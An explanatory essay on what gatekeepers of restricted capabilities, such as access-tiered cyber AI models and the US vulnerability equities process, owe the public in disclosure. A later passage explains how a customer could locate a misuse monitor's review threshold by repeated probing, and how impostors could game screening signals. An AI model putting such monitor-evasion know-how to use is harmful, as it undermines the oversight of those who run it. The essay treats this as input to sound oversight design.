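# Public reporting on restricted dangerous capabilities: what to disclose and what to withhold

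## What a restricted-capability regime is and what it owes the public

Governments and companies keep some technical capabilities out of general use because a careless or hostile user could do great harm with them. Laboratories need permission to hold the most dangerous pathogens, intelligence services need authorisation to intercept private messages, and exporters need licences for certain technologies. Agencies that discover flaws in widely used software sometimes keep them secret. In 2026 the most capable AI models were restricted too. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model that finds security flaws in software and tests how an attacker could exploit them. Only a small group of vetted customers received it, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards on its models only for security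 professionals who pass its checks. US officials have told AI firms that they will not publish their framework for reviewing advanced models under Executive Order 14409, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

A gatekeeper of this kind has good reason to keep some things secret, since a published list of unrepaired software flaws would help criminals. But an outsider who sees nothing cannot tell a careful gatekeeper from a careless or self-interested one. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, asks the practical questions of who sets the levels of access, by what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access.

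A restricted-capability regime is a set of rules under which only approved people or organisations may use a dangerous technical capability. The rules may come from a statute or from a company's terms of service, but in every regime somebody decides which applicants to approve. A developer that weakens a product for every user also reduces the danger, but this is not a regime because there are no applicants to treat well or badly. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, November 2026) reported that Tencent took this approach by removing cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release.

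### One application, from request to withdrawal

An imaginary online retailer has a red team of five employees who attack its systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The team wants an AI model that will write exploits, which are code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. The rest of this example draws realistic details from *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a page of rules that Anthropic revised on 6 October.

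The retailer first applies for access. Under Anthropic's rules, an account owner or administrator files one application on the organisation's behalf for one of three tiers. Exploit development belongs to the middle tier, Red Team Access. The application leaves a dated record of the applicant's identity, the tier and the intended work. Without such records, nobody can later establish how many organisations applied, and readers need that total as the denominator for any count of refusals.

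The decision body (the person, panel or office that grants, refuses or withdraws access) then vets the application against the access standard, the list of criteria that an applicant or a use must meet. Anthropic asks an in-house red team for proof of a security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. It also asks for the name of the team's lead and evidence of skill, such as professional certifications. The retailer must attest that it has certain controls in place, including background checks. Vetting produces a file that contains the evidence and records who checked it and which requirements, if any, the reviewer waived. A useful file also separates what the reviewer verified from what the applicant only declared.

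Suppose the reviewer asks for more evidence of skill. If the retailer already qualifies for the lower tier, Defense Access, Anthropic grants that while it reviews the rest. The retailer sends a redacted report of an earlier test, and some weeks later the decision body approves the middle tier. Anthropic aims to make such decisions within two weeks, though it warns that high demand is causing delays. The record of the decision includes the outcome, the date and, in a well-run regime, written reasons.

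The next stage is monitored use. Anthropic allows up to 75 approved users in the middle tier and normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. The logs can show who used the model, when, and which requests the safeguards blocked. They are the most detailed record in the sequence and the most dangerous to release, because they reveal the retailer's weak points.

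In the fourth month a tester mistypes an address, and the model starts to probe a supplier's server. The supplier's firewall stops it before any harm is done, but nobody had authorised the probe. A reportable incident is an event that a regime's own rules require someone to report, whether or not it caused harm, so whether the probe counts depends on the regime. If the rules cover it, there will be a report, an investigation and a record of the remedy. If they cover only actual damage, there may be no record of the probe outside the retailer.

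The gatekeeper then renews, narrows or withdraws the access, and records the date, the reason and the new limits. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rules for these later stages often lack detail. *After the Award* (2026), a study of programmes that give academics access to advanced AI, found that the public rules commonly explained who could enter but often omitted or left unresolved the duration of access, accountability and the measurement of outcomes. It also warns that counting awards without recording first use does not show whether the access ever became usable.

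### Promoting, managing and denying access

The retailer dealt with a regime that sorts applicants into tiers, which is one of several possible designs. In research on AI and cyber defence, "differential access" means deliberately shaping access to a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. It has three forms, and one gradually gives way to the next as the capability becomes more dangerous.

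A developer that promotes access makes the capability widely available and may also offer subsidies or early access to defenders who would otherwise not adopt it. This approach suits modest capabilities, especially those that free, downloadable models already match. It encourages experimentation, but oversight is weak.

A developer that manages access applies different safeguards to different users. A maker of operating systems might receive the full model with minimal safeguards, since it has strong security and its products protect millions of people. A small security firm might be able to use the model to write a proof-of-concept exploit, but not a detailed plan of attack on a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards. This adds administrative work, because somebody has to check identities, assign tiers and monitor use. Badly drawn tiers also favour organisations that already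 have plenty of expertise.

The last form, denial by default, gives only a select few people access. It fits capabilities that would give a small criminal group the reach of a state, or that could find and exploit flaws faster than the present system can disclose and repair them. The aim is still to help defenders. The owner might let almost nobody else use the model but run simulated attacks with it for organisations that want to test their defences.

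The choice between these forms depends on the model's capability and on the applicant. The UK's AI Security Institute has a scale of cyber skill from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state). Under differential access the highest score governs, so a developer should treat a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another as a 5. Applicants are judged on their ability to use the capability securely and on how many people depend on them.

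Refusing access to a restricted model can also harm people. Attackers may steal the model, build their own or use an open one that lags only slightly behind, and a water utility or hospital without access then has to defend itself with older tools. The public therefore has an interest in both kinds of error, admitting dangerous applicants and refusing useful defenders, and a gatekeeper that reports only on misuse leaves out the second.

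At present, developers mostly make these choices themselves. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, accept that this is fast but object that it lacks independent verification. They propose that an independent body define the tiers and the evidence each requires. This would move the decision from developers to that body, which would also have to answer for its conduct.

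### Why publication is not yet accountability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it has done, the forum can question the actor and reach a judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens narrowed the term, which often means little more than good behaviour, so that an observer could check whether accountability was present.

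The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from fines and vetoes to bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens thinks it should, because the possibility of a sanction, even one nobody uses, distinguishes being held to account from giving out information without commitment.

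Suppose the gatekeeper in the retailer's case publishes a yearly page listing 400 applications, 320 approvals, 80 refusals and three incidents. This is aggregate reporting, which gives totals, rates and descriptions of process instead of individual cases or technical findings. Outsiders learn something from the page, but the company may drop it next year, and nobody can make the company say whether the stray probe was among the three incidents or order a change if the answer is bad. Bovens argues that accountability requires openness, which can supply a forum with facts, but that openness is not enough because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. He had the same doubt about public reporting by government agencies, which often lacked the possibility of judgement and sanction.

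A company might reply that journalists and customers read its figures and can punish it by complaining or leaving. Bovens's definition allows for this, since it accepts informal forums, informal penalties and even self-imposed obligations. Published numbers can therefore start a process of accountability, but on their own they make a weak one, because critics have only the company's word for them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which turns Bovens's conditions into a scale for AI governance, rates an arrangement as "strained" if its information depends on self-reporting, and as "failing" if it has no competent forum or no consequences. On this scale, the imaginary yearly page would be failing unless someone had the standing to act on it.

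Involving a government beforehand does not fill the gap either. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier in collaboration with the US government. In Bovens's terms this is control, which can act before a decision, whereas accountability concerns what the actor has already done. The retailer's regime could have both, or it could have the outward form of both with little of the substance. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over advanced AI, draws on organisational research to warn that organisations can adopt procedures that make them look legitimate while their practice differs from those procedures. A forum therefore needs a way to compare the published account with the files.

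### Governance facts and technical facts

Much of the information a forum needs is not dangerous. A technical fact describes the capability or a way around its protections, such as an unrepaired flaw, a prompt that defeats a safeguard, or the signals a monitor uses to detect misuse. A governance fact describes how the gatekeeper decides and how the regime performs. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Cyber shows that a company can publish precise figures about dangerous material without publishing the material. The Indian Express reported OpenAI's statements that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. Those counts reveal no exploit, but they also don't show how OpenAI chose its customers, which is the governance question.

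Five facts about how the regime is governed matter most to an outsider: who decides on access, what standard they apply, what they have denied, what incidents have occurred and how the regime has grown. The retailer's file would contain information on all five, mixed with details the gatekeeper has reason to withhold.

| Governance fact | What the retailer's file contributes | Detail to hold back |
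|---|---|---|
| Decision body | The office that decided and who could overrule it | Names of individual reviewers |
| Access standard | The criteria applied and any waiver | Checks that catch forged evidence |
| Denials | The outcome and a general reason | The applicant's name and documents |
| Incidents | The type of event, its cause in broad terms and the remedy | The supplier's address and any flaw the probe found |
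| Growth | Numbers of organisations and users | Logs of what the users did |

The line between what to disclose and what to withhold is not always this clear, and the company drawing it has an incentive to withhold more than it needs to. In October 2026 Reuters described talks between AI companies and outside evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. According to a person with knowledge of past dealings, quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, an opinion article, draws the line between protecting technical details and protecting a company from embarrassment. That principle seems right, but someone still has to apply it in each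 case, and the company is poorly placed to be the only judge.

Reporting on the five facts is worthwhile if it helps a forum notice particular failures. One such failure is favouritism, as when the decision body waives a requirement for a business partner but enforces it against the partner's competitor. Labels can hide favouritism. Hurel argues in the RUSI commentary that "trusted partner" is not in itself a level of access and may function as a political designation rather than a technical one. Publishing the standard and the number of waivers would make favouritism harder to hide.

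A regime can also wrong people in the opposite way, by refusing access arbitrarily. Hurel recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic, and that the company cut off all customers to comply. The government cited national security. Whatever the merits of that concern, the order did not distinguish careful users from reckless ones, and people who lose access this way need to know why and where to appeal.

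Lax vetting is harder to see from outside. A very low denial rate (refused applications divided by all applications decided in the same period) may mean that reviewers approve whatever reaches them, but it may just as well mean that a clear standard deters unqualified people from applying. Finding out which requires examining the standard and a sample of application files.

Concealed accidents pose a similar difficulty, because a regime with no recorded incidents may be safe or may be hiding them. *Who Can Say No?* notes that accountability can distort behaviour when incentives reward favourable outcomes over sound decisions. If the retailer expects to lose its access for admitting to a mistyped address, its red team has a strong motive not to report the mistake.

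Access can also expand without an announcement, either because the gatekeeper adds customers or because existing customers give access to more people. OpenAI said at the launch that it would extend GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks to all approved customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for advanced security work, so outsiders knew that growth was coming. Anthropic caps its highest tier at 25 approved users per organisation and its middle tier at 75, but sets no default limit for the lowest. A count of approved organisations would not show whether the retailer had given that access to five employees or five hundred.

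## What a published fact can give away

Almost any fact about a restricted-capability regime might help someone with bad intentions, so a gatekeeper that prefers to say nothing can always find a reason. Outsiders need a test to tell good reasons from excuses. Cryptographers have worked on this problem the longest. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, as *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* translates it, is that the system should "not demand secrecy" and could fall into enemy hands "without inconvenience". The third is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

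Sooner or later an enemy will capture a machine or bribe a clerk. An army that relies only on a secret key can then choose a new key, but it would have to replace its whole system if it relied on a secret method. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the designer should assume that the enemy already has the method, though nobody is obliged to publish it.

Under this principle, a gatekeeper should write access criteria that would still keep out a hostile applicant who had read them. Anthropic asks for a bug bounty that has paid out for at least 12 months. This criterion passes because reading it does not give an impostor a year of payments. A rule that admitted anyone who named the right certificate, with no check, would fail as soon as it leaked. The principle works only if the remaining secret is small and replaceable, as a key is. A reviewer's method of spotting forged certificates roughly fits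 that description because the reviewer can switch to another method, but the site of a laboratory does not.

### When disclosure helps the defender

Military officers have a different tradition, which assumes that disclosure helps the enemy ("loose lips sink ships"). Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain when each view is right. His model has two variables. The first is how much disclosure helps attackers by pointing out a weakness they would have missed. The second is how much it helps defenders by showing them how to repair the weakness or alerting more of them to it. Together, the variables give four cases, shown here with an example of each.

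| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain: a fact anyone can look up | Open source: an encryption method that outside experts can review |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military: the position of a patrol | Information sharing: a flaw that many companies must repair and criminals could exploit |

The open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads good defences to other people. An army does better with secrecy because it knows who its defenders are and can order them to fix a weakness. Disclosure works better when many third parties need the information, it cannot be sent only to the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to act.

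Whether disclosure helps attackers depends largely on how often they can try. A hidden trap works well against the first attack on a base, but someone who can easily probe a firewall thousands of times will find out what it blocks. In a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire said computer security differs from physical security in three ways: attacks are numerous, attackers learn from each one, and they talk to each other. Aitel (2004), in *Re: Security & Obscurity*, disputed one of Swire's examples, arguing that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker lacks continuous access.

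An access programme is closer to Swire's exception. A criminal group cannot test the review process on its own computer. It has to apply under some identity and wait, perhaps for two weeks, for an answer that may contain no reasons. But it can apply through several companies and compare the results. The gatekeeper can keep its secrets for longer by limiting repeat applications and explaining less, although this also makes applying harder for honest applicants. If our imaginary retailer had received a refusal without explanation instead of a request for more evidence of skill, it would not have known what to send.

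More people also count as defenders here than in Swire's model. Honest applicants need to know how to qualify, other gatekeepers can learn from an accident, and a parliament needs facts to correct a bad rule. In a follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire separated two motives for silence, security and competition, such as keeping a trade secret from a rival. A company that sells access to a restricted model has both motives, but only the security motive belongs in a test of what would help an attacker.

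### Shallow and deep secrets

A gatekeeper that withholds something must also decide whether to admit that it exists. *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), builds on a distinction between shallow and deep secrets that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, what the boss said is a shallow secret. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is a deep secret. She can object to a shallow secret or try to find out more, but she can do nothing about a deep one.

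Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they learn it. Ten officials from one agency keep a deeper secret than ten from different agencies, because lawyers or auditors may object to what intelligence officers accept. Timing matters because people who learn of a decision after it is made can't influence it.

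Most of the usual remedies also fail against deep secrets. A request under the US Freedom of Information Act has to describe the records it seeks, and a lawsuit needs a specific complaint, so neither is much use to people who do not know that something is being withheld. Pozen's main remedy is what he calls second-order disclosure. The government publishes the types of activity it undertakes, with the reasons, procedures and legal authority, and withholds the particulars, which it can give to a legislative committee, sometimes in a classified annex. A more ambitious version is Sweden's official register of documents, which lets outsiders see that a document exists even when they may not read it. *Secret Law* (2018), an article on government rules that the public cannot read, puts a similar idea first among its principles for reform: "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law".

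If the company in the retailer's case announces that it logs unauthorised probes and sends the details to a named auditor, the mistyped address and the supplier's name are shallow secrets. They are deep secrets if nobody outside the company knows that such logs exist. In *Trade Secrets and Deep Secrets*, law professor Rochelle Dreyfuss (2024) applies the term "deep secret" to company information, such as algorithms and training data, that neither independent invention nor reverse engineering reveals. The US framework for frontier models is a shallow secret, whatever the grounds for withholding it, because outsiders know that it exists.

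However, admitting that something is secret is not enough. During the Second World War, Americans knew that their government was developing weapons in secret, but this gave them no warning of radiation experiments on human subjects. A notice has to be specific enough for a reader to guess roughly what is being withheld. Even then, someone still needs to inspect the withheld information, because it may conceal wrongdoing. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall, has drawn attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal acts by government.

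### The mosaic argument

Officials sometimes resist disclosing even outlines and totals, citing the mosaic argument that harmless facts become harmful when an adversary combines them. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observes that this is uncontroversial as a description. Intelligence agencies routinely piece together scraps of information. The dispute is over whether the argument justifies withholding a particular fact.

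In *American Civil Liberties Union v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Huvelle, 2003), the part of the civil liberties group's request still in dispute sought only totals for the department's use of new surveillance powers under the Patriot Act, the security law Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001. James Baker, the department's counsel for intelligence policy, argued that even these totals could help a spy. A spy could use the number of "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one telephone or email account to another, to judge whether changing telephones was a safe way to escape surveillance. A foreign service could use the number of US citizens and permanent residents under surveillance to judge whether it would do better to recruit such people. The number of demands for business records could show whether records held by third parties were safe from the FBI.

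An adversary may also have private knowledge that an official weighing the release of a total lacks, such as which telephones a spy network has abandoned. An agency that wrongly withholds a number can publish it the next year, but it cannot take back a number that has helped an enemy. Judge Huvelle accepted the department's case, reasoning that the totals would show how it had divided its counter-espionage resources and how often it used each tool.

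The argument has no natural limit. In a 2005 interview published by WNYC Studios, Pozen said that it could extend "to pretty much anything", because any fact can become more dangerous when combined with others. It is also nearly impossible to rebut, since the critic would have to show that no adversary anywhere has the missing information. His example of abuse was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government used the argument to close a whole class of deportation hearings instead of examining each one. Pozen wanted judges to ask whether the threat was realistic, without ignoring the experts. One court had asked this when a reporter requested summary statistics on searches whose targets receive no immediate notice, and it rejected the argument and ordered the release.

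The Attorney General's conduct after the 2003 ruling also weakens the officials' case, though not decisively. After winning the right to withhold the totals, he published one of them himself. Huvelle (2004), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. United States Department of Justice*, records that the department had never used its power to demand business records and other items. On Baker's reasoning, a total of zero should have been especially useful to an adversary. The Attorney General released it anyway to counter what he called public distortion and misinformation, and said that public confidence in law enforcement was of paramount importance. He may still have believed that the number carried some risk, but his decision shows that officials could weigh that risk against a benefit, and that they did so when the benefit was theirs. The department kept secret the number of requests that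 FBI field offices had sent to headquarters, and the court upheld that too.

The two sets of evidence in the 2003 case suggest where a limit on withholding might lie. Baker named a number, an inference someone could draw from it, and a change in behaviour that might follow. An outsider can examine that claim and ask, for instance, whether a particular spy could really learn anything about his own telephone from one national total. The FBI's records attorney gave the same general paragraph for every document, and that reasoning would justify withholding information about anything the FBI does.

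### Five questions

None of these writers supplies a ready checklist for an access regime, but five questions follow from their arguments.

1. Would the fact change what an adversary does? An adversary may find a fact interesting and still have no use for it. The gatekeeper should be able to name the changed behaviour, as Baker did.
2. Could the adversary learn it by applying? If a few cheap applications would reveal it, secrecy mostly keeps the fact from honest people.
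3. What does it reveal in combination? Here the mosaic argument gets its hearing, on condition that the gatekeeper names the other pieces and the inference they allow.
4. How fast does it go stale? A gatekeeper can publish a changed password, or a check that reviewers no longer use, with much less risk than one still in service.
5. Can an overseer do the job without it? If not, someone outside the gatekeeper has to receive it, though this need not be the general public.

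The answers guide separate decisions and do not add up to a score. A fact should be public if it would change nobody's behaviour, alone or in a combination that the gatekeeper can name, or if an applicant can easily discover it. For other facts, the answer to the fourth question determines when to publish, and the answer to the fifth determines who sees the fact in the meantime. A fact that is dangerous now but necessary for oversight belongs in a confidential annex, which goes to authorised overseers and not to the public. In a dispute over Transportation Security Administration records, a U.S. District Court (2005) used a comparable method to check the agency's redactions without revealing the text to the public. The judge privately read every passage the agency had blacked out as sensitive security information, and upheld each redaction.

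### Eight facts put to the test

The results below are judgements about a typical regime, and a gatekeeper with unusual enemies could argue for different ones.

| Fact | What can be public | What to delay or give only to overseers |
|---|---|---|
| The panel's membership | Senior members, their expertise and their interests | Names of staff who review individual files |
| General criteria | All of them | Nothing |
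| Exact screening signals | The kinds of check and who tests them | The signals, until reviewers retire them |
| Total denials | The yearly total, with the number of applications | Nothing, in most cases |
| Denials by detailed reason | A few broad reasons | The full breakdown |
| Names of approved users | Numbers and types of organisation | Organisations' names until access ends; individuals' names throughout |
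| A laboratory's location | The site, if it is already easy to find | What each building or room contains |
| The score that triggers review | Thresholds for judging a model's capability | Thresholds for detecting misuse by customers |

General criteria for access are the easiest to publish, since applicants have to know them in order to apply. Publishing screening signals is the hardest to defend. If reviewers are suspicious of companies whose web domain is less than six months old, an impostor who learns this will buy an old domain. He can learn something about the signals by applying, but only slowly, because he can't tell from a refusal which of 20 checks he failed. The gatekeeper should treat the signals much like a cryptographic key, keeping them from applicants and changing them in case they have leaked. An overseer still needs to see them, since a signal can be useless or can put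 small firms and foreign applicants at a disadvantage.

Whether to name the people involved depends on their role. An adversary could bribe or threaten a named panel member, but without names the public can't discover that a member holds shares in an applicant's competitor. Waiting to name members until they retire would lower the risk, but any conflict of interest would come to light only after their decisions had taken effect. Senior members who answer for the outcome can reasonably accept publicity as part of the job. Junior reviewers have less power and less protection, and an auditor can check their interests in private.

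Publishing the names of customers with access to an exploit-writing model puts them in more direct danger, because attackers learn where they could steal that access. If a retailer is on the list, an attacker could use its staff's professional profiles to find the five people worth deceiving. Attackers couldn't get this list by applying for access themselves. But an overseer checking for favouritism has to know which organisations were approved, so the full list belongs in the annex. Once an organisation's access has ended, its name is much less useful to a thief and can be published with the next year's figures. An organisation can also be named if it has chosen to announce its own access.

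Publishing a laboratory's address often adds little danger, because a determined adversary can find many laboratories through job advertisements or scientific papers. Neighbours and fire crews also have good reason to know what is nearby. Delaying publication does not help, since the building will still be there in ten years. The harm comes from combining the address with other details. A thief who also has a list of the site's pathogens knows where to go for a particular one, and with a floor plan he knows which door to use. A gatekeeper can therefore publish the site and the inventory at different levels of detail, for example by naming the site but including its pathogens only in a national total. The case for withholding the address is much stronger if the site is not already known.

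Baker's argument comes up again with published totals. An adversary who reads the imaginary yearly page, with its 400 applications and 80 refusals, learns that the gatekeeper refused one applicant in five. But most of the applicants were presumably honest, so the rate is a poor guide to a forged application's chances. A total of zero refusals would encourage him more. It would also warn any parliament that the vetting might be lax, and a gatekeeper should not be able to hide lax vetting on the grounds that criminals would want to know about it.

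Detailed reasons for refusals can help an adversary, who can compare them with his own attempts. Say a group submitted five applications with forged certificates, and the gatekeeper then reports three refusals for forgery that year. The group now knows that reviewers failed to record at least two of its forgeries as such, and it can look for what those two had in common. A broader category, such as "evidence insufficient: 45", would give the group almost no useful information. Small entries also let a reader work out a hidden number by subtraction. Publishing a year late helps little if the reviewers still use the same checks.

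The risk of publishing the score that triggers review depends on who is being scored and what they can observe. A monitor might rate each request from 1 to 100 for signs of misuse and send those with high scores to a human. A customer who could predict the ratings and see which requests went to review would need at most seven well-chosen attempts to find the threshold, because each result halves the remaining range. Keeping the threshold secret would then achieve little. If customers can't tell which requests are reviewed, they learn nothing from an attempt, and publishing the threshold would reveal something they couldn't discover by probing. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) identified the relevant variable in Swire's model as the amount an attacker learns from each attack. It also noted that Swire thought secrecy greatly helps the defender in surveillance.

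Publishing the threshold for restricting a model gives little away. If a regime restricts every model that scores 5 or more on a scale of cyber skill, the developer will learn the rule when it submits a model. Some developers may try to score just under the threshold, but they can do that whether or not it is public. Publishing it lets outsiders ask why a model that scored 5 went on general sale.

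## Who decides, and by what standard

Two US review processes show how much a decision body can disclose about itself. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process decides whether the government tells a software company about a flaw an agency has found or keeps it secret for use in spying and hacking. ("Equities" are the agencies' interests in the outcome.) The participating agencies are public, but little is published about their decisions. In 2017, the health department published the criteria for its review of research that could make pathogens more dangerous, but it did not publish a list of the people who applied them.

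### The charter for software flaws

The US government created the equities process in 2010 and kept its existence classified until 2014, so no outsider could ask whether agencies followed it. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, and Bloomberg News reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had exploited it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that the government had a formal process weighted towards disclosure. Agencies had not followed that process for three of the years it was secret. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, says in Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and that it did so internally.

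A lawsuit made the charter public in 2016, and the White House published a revised version on 15 November 2017. Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a popular email server. The flaw can enter the process only if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The NSA sends the secretariat a description of the flaw and a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. The secretariat, which the NSA runs, has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with an interest in the outcome then has five business days to agree or object.

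If the agencies' experts can't settle a disagreement, the case goes to the Equities Review Board. Its members come from the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, and from the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The board votes if it can't reach consensus. An agency that objects to the result can appeal up through the committees of the National Security Council, but the maker of the email server can't appeal because it doesn't know about the case.

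If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw normally has seven business days to tell the maker. If the board chooses to withhold, it looks at the flaw again a year later, or sooner if the government learns that criminals or another state are exploiting it. The board can also take a middle course by warning only selected organisations, limiting how the government uses the flaw, or tipping off the maker by "indirect means", a phrase the charter does not explain.

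Most of the agencies have a known institutional interest, so the list shows outsiders which interests are represented, but not whose interests usually prevail. The Commerce Department represents businesses that depend on secure software, while the CIA wants ways into foreign computers. Some agencies have both interests. The Justice Department, for example, includes the FBI, which investigates hackers and also hacks suspects' devices.

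The charter also publishes its criteria, in four groups. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement, including whether an agency has another way to get the same information. The other two groups cover the government's relations with industry and with other countries. Disclosure is the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

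None of these criteria has a published weight, and probably nobody could assign one. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zetter Zero Day that even Microsoft finds it hard to judge the risk from many flaws, because it can't tell how many other companies have built the faulty code into medical devices or banking machines. Some regimes can be more exact. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long published numerical thresholds, such as encryption bit length, while keeping assessment methods classified, and she wants the same for AI models. Software flaws have no comparable measure. An outsider can learn from the equities criteria what the board should consider, but could rarely use them to predict a decision or prove one wrong.

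Some flaws never reach the board because the charter exempts those that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign partner on condition of secrecy. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to unlock the iPhone of an attacker in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. Without the exemption, sellers and allies might stop supplying flaws to the government. But the exemption also lets an agency avoid review by choosing what to buy and on what terms.

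### Thirty-nine disclosures

Congress made reporting on the process compulsory in December 2019, in a provision printed alongside the U.S. Code's *Report on national security systems*. The Director of National Intelligence must send the intelligence committees a classified report each year, with an unclassified appendix. In March 2022 Congress added a requirement to publish the appendix. The two documents have different contents:

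| Figure for the year | Classified report | Public appendix | Published for fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws submitted for review | Required | Not required | No |
| Flaws disclosed to makers or the public | Required | Required | 39 |
| Disclosed flaws known to be repaired | Not required | Required | "Unknown" |
| Flaws excluded from review, by category | Required | Not required | No |
| Votes and appeals | Not required | Not required | No |

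Senator Ron Wyden published ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the first such appendix to become public. Of the 39 flaws that the government disclosed, 29 had been considered for the first time and 10 had been reconsidered from earlier years. Congress had required the number of flaws repaired but had not required anyone to collect the data. The appendix does not give that number because the intelligence agencies do not collect the information. According to Zetter Zero Day, which in early 2025 found no appendix for any year but 2023, the duty to publish dates back to 2018.

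The most important missing number is how many flaws the government kept. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. If that rate held for new cases in fiscal 2023, the 29 disclosures came from about 32 reviews and the board kept three, but the appendix would have been the same if the board had kept 29. Keeping three would fit an estimate by Healey (2022), a Columbia University researcher, that the government keeps "probably only single digits" a year. But that estimate predates the 2016 leak of NSA hacking tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers.

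The true figure may be higher than three, because the board had previously decided at least once to keep each of the ten reconsidered flaws. If ten left the stockpile through disclosure every year, the board would have to add at least ten a year to stop it shrinking. If the board disclosed 29 new flaws and kept ten, the disclosure rate at first review would be 74 per cent. This calculation assumes that 2023 was an ordinary year, which nobody outside can check. The board may have disclosed an unusually large number of old flaws that year. Figures for a few more years would help show whether it regularly discloses that many.

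How long the government had held the ten flaws matters as well as their number, but the appendix doesn't give this. A 2017 study by RAND, a research organisation, looked at one set of flaws that a private seller had made available to the government and found that they generally survived for seven years or more. During that time, anyone else who found the same flaw could use it against the public. It would be useful to know whether the board released the ten because someone else had started exploiting them. If so, others were rediscovering flaws the government held, and the case for keeping similar ones would be weaker.

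Even complete totals would not show whether the board decided well, because they count a flaw in a product that protects thousands of companies the same as a flaw in an obscure program. The Shadow Brokers' leak revealed that the NSA had held on to flaws in network equipment made by Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Healey concluded that the agency had probably not broken the president's policy directly, but had almost certainly violated its intent. An aide to Wyden has asked for information that would better reflect the quality of the decisions: how many are unanimous, how often agencies with offensive missions outvote the defensive ones, and how many follow an appeal. Kenway and Garcia (2021), in *To Patch or Not to Patch*, had already found that the process lacked enough accountability, transparency and public trust.

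An adversary could probably do little with the number of flaws kept. A foreign intelligence service presumably assumes that the United States keeps some, and learning that the number is 5 or 50 would not tell it which products to stop using. A sudden rise might reveal that American hackers had become more productive, but it is hard to name anything the service would then do differently. The number of reconsidered flaws, ten, arguably gave it more to work with. It could go through that year's security repairs, guess which ones closed a flaw that the United States had been keeping, and search its old records for signs of a break-in. If ODNI could publish the number reconsidered, the case for hiding the total kept is weak, though ODNI might reasonably give a range.

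AI may soon make the board's case-by-case method impractical. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that an "AI-driven flood of vulnerabilities" demands changes to the process. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Cyber include 588 previously unknown Linux flaws, about 15 times the number of flaws the government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. Ten agencies could not debate each of those in a monthly meeting. They would probably need rules for whole classes of flaws, and whoever assigned a flaw to a class would often decide whether it was disclosed.

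The law already requires some reporting on that earlier decision. For each intelligence agency, the U.S. Code requires a report to the committees that gives the title of the official who decides whether a flaw must enter review and describes how the official decides. The agency must also report any significant change within 30 days. These reports are unclassified, though they may have a classified annex. Congress can learn from them which office to question, but they don't name the person who holds it. The government has to publish only the annual appendix, so it can keep these reports from the public. Apart from the reporting duty, the whole process is set by policy, not law, so a president can change the default from disclosing flaws to keeping them.

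### A pathogen panel without a public roster

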